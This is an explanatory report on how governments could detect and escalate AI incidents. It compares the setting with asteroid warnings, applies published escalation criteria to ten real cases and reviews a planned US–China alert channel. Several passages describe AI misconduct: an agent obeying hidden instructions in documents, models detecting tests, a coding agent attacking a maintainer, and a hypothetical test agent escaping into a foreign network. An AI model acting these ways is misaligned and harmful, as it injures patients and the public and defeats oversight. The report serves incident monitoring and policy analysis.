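Suppose the AI institute in the developer's country found that the model obeyed hidden text in eight out of a hundred trials. The test measured only how often the model obeys an instruction that is already in the text it reads. For an overdose to happen, somebody also has to plant an instruction in a document that reaches the agent, the agent needs permission to change doses, and the pharmacist has to miss the change. The test result therefore doesn't mean that eight percent of hospitals will have overdoses.

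The danger could also be greater than the test suggests, because an attacker can try thousands of documents and keep the ones that work. Test results also depend on settings and judges, as the institutes' joint tests showed. A low score may therefore be the result of a weak test, and ordinary precautions may be enough to stop a danger that scored high.

AI institutes deal with incomplete evidence mainly by improving their methods. Gomez and colleagues instead proposed criteria for escalating a few extreme cases before anyone has confirmed harm. One such case is a model that, in actual use, helps somebody with a biological or chemical weapon, because there is little time to intervene and the harm may be irreversible. Most findings are less extreme, and governments need someone to judge the overall risk they indicate.

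### The International AI Safety Report

The job of judging risk from incomplete evidence falls largely to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated it. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat sits within the UK AI Security Institute, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, one on AI capabilities and one on safeguards, because a yearly report could not keep up with the subject. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

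The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) was written with contributions from more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over its content. According to the report, an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU provided only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular policy. Governments can therefore point out errors but cannot rewrite findings they dislike. The drawback is that no government has to accept the findings.

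The International AI Safety Report describes the strength of evidence in ordinary words and sets out what researchers still don't know about each risk. For example, it says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. This does not mean the tests showed that the models do help. On the possibility that people lose control of AI systems, the report says that experts differ widely about how likely it is, and it does not average their estimates. It also warns that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and that some models can detect when someone is testing them.

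This approach shows disagreement openly, but it makes risks hard to compare. If one chapter describes its evidence as "limited" and another describes its evidence as "early", a minister cannot tell which risk has stronger evidence behind it. It is also hard to check later whether the judgments were too cautious or too bold.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, deals with this problem by giving its authors two scales with fixed terms.

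| | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How well founded a finding is | How probable an outcome is |
| Basis | The amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees | Statistics, models or expert judgement |
| Terms | Very low, low, medium, high, very high | From "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%); "likely" means 66–100% |

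Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. A person who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent. A stranger who guesses that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing has given a low probability with hardly any confidence. The climate panel generally uses the likelihood scale only for findings in which it has high confidence, so that a precise number doesn't hide weak evidence.

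AI reviewers could adopt the confidence scale now. They might report high confidence that agents like the hospital's sometimes obey hidden instructions in tests, but low confidence about how often this injures patients. A minister would learn that the fault is real and that the missing information is about hospitals, not the model. The likelihood scale would be much harder to use, because climate scientists have long temperature records and physical models, while AI reviewers have incident lists with large gaps and tests of models that developers may replace within months. Their probability estimates would often be little more than opinions, although writing down a number makes even an opinion easier to check later.

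### When a doubtful warning is worth sending

A warning can be worth sending even when an official has low confidence that the danger is real. Suppose the warning costs C and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss of L. If the probability of the danger is p, the expected loss without the warning is pL. The warning is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

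In an example with invented numbers, warning hospitals about the agent takes one unit of pharmacists' time (C = 1), and preventing a wave of overdoses saves 50 units (L = 50). The threshold is then 1/50, or 2 percent. If officials send 50 warnings at that probability, on average one will concern a real danger and 49 will be false alarms. The warnings use 50 units and prevent a loss of 50, so there is no net benefit. At a probability of 10 percent, the same 50 warnings would on average prevent five such losses, or 250 units, and 45 would still be false alarms. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't mean that officials are doing their job badly.

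The formula leaves out some things that matter in practice. If half the hospitals ignore the warning, it prevents only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 4 percent. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to ignore later warnings, so the threshold can rise over time. It also makes sense to wait if better evidence will arrive tomorrow and a day's delay is harmless, even when p is already above the threshold.

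Warnings also differ greatly in how much disruption they cause. A confidential message to another government causes little, so even a small probability of harm justifies sending one. Ordering every hospital to switch the agent off is far more disruptive and needs better evidence. A warning system should therefore have a separate threshold for each action, set before an emergency puts officials under pressure. Astronomers have built a system like this for asteroids.

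### How the asteroid system divides the work

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks asteroids and warns of possible impacts. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of national space agencies, works out how a spacecraft could deflect an asteroid. Both began in 2014 after the UN General Assembly welcomed proposals for a common response, partly so that countries without their own telescopes would hear of a threat. NASA coordinates IAWN, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG. IAWN sends its warnings to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes them on to every member state.

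IAWN and SMPAG wanted to agree in advance on what counts as a credible threat, according to SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018). They had already presented a set of thresholds to a UN committee in their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

| Action | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
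|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Countries begin preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning possible space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The groups chose the 10-metre limit because most objects larger than that have effects that could reach the ground. They chose the 20-metre limit because an object of about 18 metres did surprising damage when it exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013. Mission planning starts at a much lower probability than preparing towns does, because missions need decades of preparation. The groups described the 1 percent limit as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late, and they thought governments could understand it. Under the formula above, 1 percent would be the right threshold if a warning prevented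 a loss a hundred times greater than its cost, although the groups did not derive it that way.

The division lets astronomers in IAWN calculate the probability of an impact without having to decide whether it justifies an expensive mission. The space agencies in SMPAG, which decide about missions, can't adjust the probability to suit their budgets because they don't calculate it. In practice the separation is looser, since NASA and ESA belong to both groups.

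### The rise and fall of asteroid 2024 YR4

The first real test of the thresholds came in January 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the events for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed closest to Earth. Within hours, observers in Arizona, Australia and Japan had confirmed it, including an independent astronomer with a 26-centimetre telescope. All the measurements went to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the world's clearing house for such data.

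Three centres (one at NASA, one at ESA and NEODyS in Italy) then separately calculated a chance of about 0.05 percent that the asteroid would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. Further observations usually bring such a figure down to zero quickly, but in this case it kept rising.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 21 | NASA's centre estimates 0.55% |
| January 27 | All three centres put the probability above 1% |
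| January 29 | IAWN issues its warning, at 1.3% |
| January 30 | The UN office notifies member states |
| February 5 | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
| February 18 | The estimate peaks at 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) and 2.3% (NEODyS) |
| February 20–21 | The probability falls below 1% |
| February 24 | IAWN gives the all-clear, at 0.004% |

The probability rose because the observations were improving, not because the astronomers had made mistakes. At first they knew only that in December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a very long strip of space, and the Earth took up a tiny part of that strip. Each good observation shortened the strip, so as long as the Earth remained inside it, the Earth took up a larger share and the probability went up. If the strip were a hundred times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance of a hit would be roughly 1 percent, and at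 a third of that length, roughly 3 percent. Eventually the strip shrank until it no longer included the Earth, and the probability collapsed.

The astronomers could predict this pattern. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, ran simulations and told his colleagues that the estimate had a 70 percent chance of passing 1 percent. This gave NASA officials about two weeks to prepare for a warning they might have to send.

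IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), was unusually clear about what was still unknown. It put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and listed the regions at risk, from the eastern Pacific to South Asia. It gave the asteroid almost a 99 percent chance of missing. It also said that astronomers could gather more data until early April, and then not again until 2028. By April, according to the network, the probability of impact might reach "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1 percent.

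The asteroid, at its best estimated size, also met the conditions for SMPAG to start planning missions. The warning, which took little effort, had gone out at once, but SMPAG treats the thresholds as guidance and held off on the more expensive response. Its members expected much better data by the end of April or May, and a three-month delay would do little harm with almost eight years to go. If the estimated risk had still been high when the asteroid faded from view, they could have started planning then.

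IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) went to the same recipients less than four weeks after the warning and closed the case. A formal all-clear is easy to leave out of a warning system, but without one some governments might have gone on preparing for an asteroid that was going to miss. The miss does not show that the warning was wrong, since an asteroid with a 1.3 percent chance of hitting should miss about 99 times out of 100. A single case can't show that the probabilities were accurate either. The threshold does not seem to produce constant alarms, since IAWN's website still listed only these two notifications in May 2026.

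Parts of the response went badly. Radar could have measured the orbit very precisely, but the asteroid moved out of range around December 29, just as astronomers were noticing that it deserved attention. Borzych reports that specialists who study asteroids' size and composition did not routinely watch the risk lists and missed their best chance to observe it. NASA has since experimented with earlier automatic alerts, which will inevitably cause more false alarms. One newspaper wrongly added countries to the map of places at risk, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

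The thresholds also did not cover impacts on the Moon. After an impact on the Earth was ruled out, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose to about 4 percent. Such an impact might have affected satellites, but IAWN had no instructions to monitor it. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, the James Webb Space Telescope settled the question in February 2026 by observing the asteroid two years earlier than most people had thought possible. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that those observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

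### Why AI lacks comparable measurements

The three asteroid centres used different methods but the same data. Observatories around the world all measured the asteroid's position against stars with known positions and reported it to one place. Most of them stated how large their errors might be. Analysts gave less weight to measurements without error estimates and threw out some that relied on old star catalogues. At the peak, the three results differed by less than one percentage point and were all well above the threshold, so the disagreement did not affect the decision.

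AI has no common measurement of this kind. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in a thousand. The two categories overlap only partly, and OpenAI counted people while Anthropic counted conversations. Gomez and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare or combine such figures until the companies agree on definitions. Even then, outsiders would need access to the underlying data. Anyone with a large enough telescope can observe an asteroid's position, but in AI the data usually belongs to the company under examination.

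Some of the difficulty would remain even if every developer opened its logs. A developer can change a model overnight, and an attacker who reads a warning can change tactics. An asteroid follows known laws of physics and doesn't react to being watched, so a measurement from January is still useful in February. The hospital's agent could also do harm on any day, in any of a possibly growing number of hospitals, while the asteroid could do harm on only one day in 2032. Nobody can calculate a single probability of harm from the agent the way the three centres did for the asteroid.

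A threshold of 1 percent would therefore mean little for AI at present, because two competent institutes could assess the same agent and arrive at 0.1 and 10 percent. Thresholds based on observable events, such as a death, a stolen model or the same fault in two countries, would be more workable. AI institutes could also copy the parts of the asteroid system that don't depend on precise measurement. They could state in every warning what they don't know and when they expect to know more, and send an all-clear if the danger turns out not to exist. Governments could let one group assess the evidence and another decide what to do about it. Independent checks would take more effort, but two institutes could at least analyse the same incident logs and publish separate conclusions, so that other countries could see how far they differ.

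## Deciding when other countries should be told

Once officials think the overdoses are probably real, they have to decide whether to tell other countries. Gomez and colleagues found no working test for this decision, so they proposed one in April 2026. Officials would use its eight criteria to decide whether to escalate the incident, alert other countries or discard the case.

The criteria were chosen from 27 candidates because they bear on the decision, resemble something in an existing law or warning system, and rely on information that officials could realistically have. They don't include whether anyone intended the harm, because officials rarely know that early on and other countries may need to act either way.

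### The eight criteria

An assessor works down the list and stops as soon as an answer settles the outcome.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did an AI system contribute to the incident, and how confident is the assessor? | If not, discard; if the evidence is weak, keep the case open and investigate |
| Scope | Do the rules exclude this use of AI, such as military use? | If so, discard |
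| Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that they are contained? Has the developer lost its confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system? | If any answer is yes, escalate at once |
| Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | If so, assess the incidents together |
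| Harm | Does the harm fit one of ten categories, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any of them? | If both, escalate |
| Spread | Has the incident caused confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions? If not, is harm still spreading across borders? | Confirmed harm in two: escalate. Still spreading: escalate if containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, otherwise alert |
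| Permanent harm | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| Near miss | Would the incident have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault affect other developers or countries? | If both, alert; otherwise discard |

The immediate triggers don't require confirmed harm, much like the health rules' list of diseases that countries must always notify.

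Under the pattern criterion, incidents count as related if they happen within about 30 days of each other and share a technical cause, such as the same model or training data. The limit is about 60 days for incidents that involve the same kind of deployment or the same group of people. It is about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, because reports from separate developers take longer to accumulate. A developer can check its own model for technical causes, but comparing different developers' models requires a central body that receives reports from all of them.

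In the hospital's case, the agent contributed to the overdoses, no exclusion applies, and none of the immediate triggers has occurred. If the patients recover, the harm is probably level 3 (substantial), which is too low to justify escalation by itself. But hospitals abroad run the same model and only its foreign developer can repair it, so the assessor escalates the case under the spread criterion. If the only cause had been wrong permissions that the hospital's contractor set and then corrected, the problem would not be spreading and the assessor would discard the case.

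Gomez and colleagues judge whether harm is permanent using a number, D, for the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). An assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring society. For example, a developer can block a source of poisoned training data within hours but may have to retrain the model to remove its effects.

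The first estimate of D should be the highest the evidence allows, because wrongly downgrading an incident can waste the only chance to act. This is sensible, but the criterion requires only that D be above zero. Almost any incident leaves some permanent harm in the worst case, so in practice the decision will depend on whether the harm has consequences abroad.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, chosen to cover four areas of risk (cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, and manipulation or psychological harm) and to include difficult cases. They then varied the facts to see when the outcome would change.

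| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion | Effect of changing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate | Harm | Use of other developers' models would add two more reasons, pattern and spread |
| Grok users mass-produce sexual deepfakes | Escalate | Spread | The original facts are enough |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss | Escalate if the agents had more users and wider permissions, or if thieves had used the stolen access to move money |
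| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Spread | A rise among children would strengthen the case |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Near miss | Many such attacks would probably escalate |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Cause | Escalate at once if AI had helped to make the poison |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Scope | None tested |
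| OpenAI allegedly does not warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | Cause | Full assessment if the AI had encouraged the attacker |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI | Escalate | Harm | Still escalates in all three variations |
| A linked network plants disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Harm | Still escalates in all three variations |

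The evidence for even a well-documented incident can come from a single source. In the espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected and investigated the attack, and published the account. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims.

The test shows that the criteria can separate very different cases, but not how often they give the right answer. The last incident in the table is part of the one above it, so there were only nine separate cases. Gomez and colleagues judged all the cases themselves, after the events. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree, and recommend exercises with officials and developers. No government has yet had to rely on the criteria in an emergency.

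Some of the results are already hard to reproduce. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions from scope, yet they discarded the military case as out of scope. An assessor who followed the written criterion would have considered the alleged civilian deaths and probably escalated the case. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring serious military cases to another body, which would at least leave a record. The coding agent case also fits poorly, because the agent did attack the maintainer, so it was not a near miss.

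### How the deepfakes escalated

In January 2026, thousands of people used Grok, xAI's AI model, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, they produced about 6,700 images an hour and shared them on the social network X. The users acted independently, and no single image would have looked like an international emergency.

The AI's role was clear, the scope criterion did not exclude the case, and none of the immediate triggers applied. Someone assessing the images one at a time would have rated each at level 2 or 3, below the threshold for severe harm, and might have discarded thousands of cases. Under the pattern criterion, an assessor considers the images together because they came from the same model behaviour and the same kind of use.

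Gomez and colleagues give two different accounts of why the case escalates. In their general discussion, the combined harm reaches level 4 or 5, which is enough to escalate it. In their detailed assessment, the harm stays at level 3, and the case escalates because of how far it had spread, with regulators in twelve jurisdictions having opened investigations. The detailed assessment follows the severity scale more closely. Level 4 is designed for tangible damage, and the scale has no good measure of humiliation or distress.

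The scale also does not let level 3 harm in several categories, such as privacy and civil rights, add up to level 4. It does not treat harm to children as more serious either, although Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 10 percent of the recovered material depicted minors in sexual activities. Grouping the images showed how widespread and international the harm was, but barely changed the severity rating. If the number and age of the victims could raise the rating, the case would probably escalate as severe harm without counting jurisdictions.

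### Whether discarding the ricin plot was right

In November 2025, Indian authorities arrested people over an alleged plot to use ricin, a lethal poison. They seized chemicals for making it and found evidence that someone had scouted targets. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI. Gomez and colleagues therefore excluded the case because it did not meet the cause criterion.

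This result is reasonable because counting every terror plot as a possible AI incident would make the real ones hard to find among police cases, and police and intelligence agencies already have their own ways to warn other countries about poisons. The criteria also worked well in the variation, since confirmed help from AI would have led to immediate escalation.

But discarding the case means treating missing evidence as evidence that AI wasn't involved. Investigators or an AI developer might hold the accused's conversations with a chatbot, and neither is likely to publish them. The written criterion is to keep a case open when confidence is low, so the assessor should have kept this one open based on the public facts. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold for investigation" status. They do, because asking a few developers whether the accused used their models takes little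 effort, and a model that helped one person make ricin could help others elsewhere.

### Data, definitions and triggers

Gomez and colleagues describe triggers as the last of three layers, after data and definitions. If the trigger is serious harm to health, somebody first has to know that a person fell ill, then use an agreed definition to decide whether the illness was serious.

Drug regulators can often trace an injury to a particular batch of medicine. AI incident reports are much less specific, and more than a third of recent incidents have no known developer. More data from developers would help, but not in every case. Three of the four linked incidents in the Russian influence campaign left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems.

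The spread criterion depends on whether the affected country can cope, which officials can't work out in the middle of an emergency. Gomez and colleagues suggest that countries describe their capacity in advance on a standard form. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's comparison of 24 countries could supply some of that information, though only from what countries publish.

Gomez and colleagues want most of the work on definitions and data done before triggers are set. But triggers shouldn't wait too long, because early ones can show which definitions and data are missing. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) links red lines, which are limits on unacceptable uses and capabilities of AI, to incident monitoring, because monitoring provides the evidence needed to refine and enforce them. Gomez and Machado also think that imperfect working definitions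 would be useful now. A government could start with theft of model weights, which is fairly easy to define, while it works on a measure of psychological harm.

### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that could cause governments to miss incidents. Some of their claims about the law need correcting.

The criticism that reporting rules wait for confirmed harm is fair for California's SB 53. The law requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, which they may never learn about. Gomez and colleagues mostly cite the definition in the law's whistleblower provisions instead of the one for incident reporting, but the two are similar enough that their conclusion holds.

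The criticism is less fair to the EU, whose Code of Practice already has signatories report stolen weights and other serious security breaches even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues mention this duty, but it doesn't fit their broader claim that current triggers need confirmed harm. But the Code has no similar reporting deadline for when a model helps someone plan a biological attack, or when a developer loses control of a model that remains on the developer's own computers. The AI Office also doesn't have to pass the reports to governments outside the EU.

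SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm applies to a single incident, so several smaller incidents with the same cause can't be combined to reach it. Gomez and colleagues find no rule for grouping incidents in the EU's AI Act either. But Article 73 of the enacted Act applies its two-day reporting deadline to a "widespread infringement" as well as to disruption of critical infrastructure, which Gomez and colleagues say is the only case it covers. That term includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at the same time, and the harm only has to be likely.

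The EU's rule for patterns is therefore limited. It wouldn't connect the same fault in two companies' products, it depends on a breach of EU law, and it applies only to high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed the reporting duty for these systems after Gomez and colleagues had finished their analysis. The EU's financial rules on grouping incidents go further.

**Using legal terms as triggers.** The AI Act counts an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as one kind of serious incident. Before a developer could monitor for this, somebody would have to list the obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out how to detect a breach in the developer's data. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. These are quicker to apply but can exclude serious cases. For example, SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries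 is clear, but it excludes an incident with exactly 50.

Criteria for single events are a poor fit for lasting conditions such as psychological harm from chatbots, which has no obvious start or end. Once assessors confirm the harm in two countries, the spread criterion is met permanently. Governments would then have to keep escalating the same problem indefinitely or learn to ignore it.

### Reporting a change instead of a condition

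For ongoing harm, Gomez and colleagues propose escalating when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure each one continuously, and then agree with governments on how much change to tolerate.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 5,000 of them (0.05 percent) normally show signs of a mental health crisis. The developer has to report if the rate goes above 0.06 percent (6,000 people) for two weeks in a row. After an update, the number rises to 6,500 one week and 6,800 the next, so the developer sends a report. Other countries can then check whether their own users are affected, and the developer can consider reversing the update.

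A tolerance like this could already have been useful. Gomez and colleagues note that in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, moderate and severe "disempowerment potential" became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody had agreed how large an increase would justify telling a government.

The method can also miss harm. If the chatbot's users doubled to 20 million and the rate stayed the same, 10,000 people would show signs of a crisis each week and no report would follow. A slow increase could also go unnoticed. If the rate grew by 1 percent of its previous value every week, it would be about 68 percent higher after a year, but a developer that compared each week only with the last would never see a jump. If the developer compared each week with the original baseline instead, the increase would pass the tolerance in week 19.

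A baseline can also make existing harm seem acceptable. A developer whose rate had always been 0.2 percent would have four times as many cases per user as the developer in the example, and might never have to report. Besides watching for changes in the rate, governments should therefore set an upper limit on it and track the total number of people affected.

### Too many warnings or too few

Seven of the ten test incidents led to an escalation or an alert. The OECD's Monitor adds about 10 to 30 incidents and hazards a day, depending on which of its two figures is right. If the same share of these led to a message, each focal point would receive about 7 to 21 a day. The real share would probably be much lower, because Gomez and colleagues deliberately chose notable cases, but it can't be estimated from their test.

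The spread criterion is the most likely to cause excessive warnings. As written, it requires escalation of any incident with confirmed harm in two jurisdictions, however minor the harm. If a shop's chatbot gave bad refund advice to one customer in France and another in Japan, and each lost a little money, both governments would have to treat it as an international incident. Requiring at least level 3 harm before escalation would remove most such cases.

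The time limits in the pattern criterion create the opposite risk. Three hospitals running the same faulty model could have overdoses 40 days apart, and the 30-day limit would prevent them from being linked. Investigators linked the incidents in the Russian campaign only months or years later. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reopen an expired window. Keeping old cases searchable and reopening them when new evidence arrives would take little effort.

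A false alert is easier to correct than a missed warning, because a government can follow a false alert with an all-clear but cannot recover the time lost by failing to warn. The threshold for alerts can therefore be lower than the threshold for escalation, as long as there are few enough alerts for officials abroad to read them all. After a year, governments could count how many alerts led anyone to find or fix a problem, and how many discarded cases turned out to be serious.

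## Alert lines between governments and sharing among companies

Criteria for warning other countries are of little use unless one government has someone to send the warning and another has someone to read it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Six large American developers have a separate agreement to warn one another. Neither arrangement includes the foreign hospital with the eleven overdoses, but both show how hard it is to get rivals to share bad news.

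### The US–China channel so far

Before 2026, the United States and China had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that included the first round of the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that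 Washington had kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. The account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

Trump and Xi adopted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House described the outcome similarly, but wrote "super intelligence" and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese statement was one page long and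 had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations blamed a lack of time and expected the November round to deal with specific problems. According to its post, which Wallstreetcn reproduced as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the two sides still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

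On November 10, Bessent said in a New York speech that the US and China had accepted the idea of a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the talks technical and "still a work in progress", with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. Both men could be right, since agreeing to have a channel is much easier than agreeing on what to send through it. Shortly before the next summit, Reuters' sources said that the mechanism was not yet operating and that communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply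 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but its account does not mention the channel. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own summary. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

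The summit was separate from the dialogue officials had promised for November. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave November 27 as the date and reported that officials were preparing the meeting within the two countries' trade consultations. As of early December, it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The table separates what the two governments have agreed from what they have not made public.

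| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes, both governments have agreed to set one up |
| Is it working? | Not in mid-November, according to Reuters' sources |
| Which incidents trigger a message? | "AI incidents" in the Chinese text and "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech, with no public definition of either |
| Who sends and receives messages? | No office named |
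| How quickly must each side warn and reply? | No public deadline |
| How do companies pass information to it? | No public procedure |
| What happens if a side stays silent? | No public rule |

The two governments may have agreed on more in private, but a developer that found its agent inside a Chinese network could not learn from public documents whom to call.

### What a working line needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it escapes and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity company. Engineers in China would see an intrusion from American computers, but they couldn't tell whether a test had gone wrong or the US military was preparing to cut off the power. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

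For a useful message to reach the engineers, six things have to work.

1. **Domestic reporting.** The developer has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. At present, the Chinese electricity company might have to report within an hour under China's cybersecurity rules, while a Californian developer might have 15 days or no duty to report at all. China could therefore be planning its response before anyone in Washington knew what had happened.
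2. **A shared threshold.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger suits this case better because the danger of a misunderstanding begins with the intrusion, before the lights go out.
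3. **Named staff.** Each side needs people on duty at all hours who understand the technology and may send a first message without waiting for a minister. Triolo suggests placing them in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.
4. **A message format.** The first message should include the time of the intrusion, the networks and internet addresses involved, whether the developer has stopped the agent, and what is still unknown. With fixed fields, staff can translate it quickly and see what is missing.
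5. **Verification.** The recipient has to know that the message really came from the other government, and needs something to check it against. If the message lists the addresses the agent used and the times it connected, the engineers can look for the same entries in their own logs.
6. **Rules for reply.** The recipient should confirm receipt within a set time, even if it has nothing else to say. Both sides also need a rule for sending corrections and an all-clear.

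Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach the leaders of both governments if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. An alert line would help mainly with accidents and attacks by criminals, because a government that attacks deliberately is unlikely to warn the other.

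Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models, define thresholds and follow up, an endorsement from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". This seems right, since none of the six requirements is mainly about communications equipment. The leaders can already telephone each other, but they could share little about the agent unless a company had first told them about it.

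### The hotline and the risk reduction centres

The United States and the Soviet Union built two different kinds of line. They agreed to set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in June 1963, after important messages between their leaders had taken many hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carried text rather than speech so that each leader could read a careful translation and take time to answer. The agreement set out the equipment and required each side to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not list events that either side had to report.

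The hotline worked well when a leader had something urgent to explain. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI line would similarly let a government explain alarming activity before the other side misreads it. However, a president might know much less about what a runaway AI agent was doing than Johnson knew about his aircraft.

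The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to create in September 1987, handle more routine business. Staff in Washington and Moscow exchange notices in set formats at any hour. Under a May 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. Officers can compare the launch they see with the notice they received. Regular exchanges also give them practice with the equipment before an unusual message arrives.

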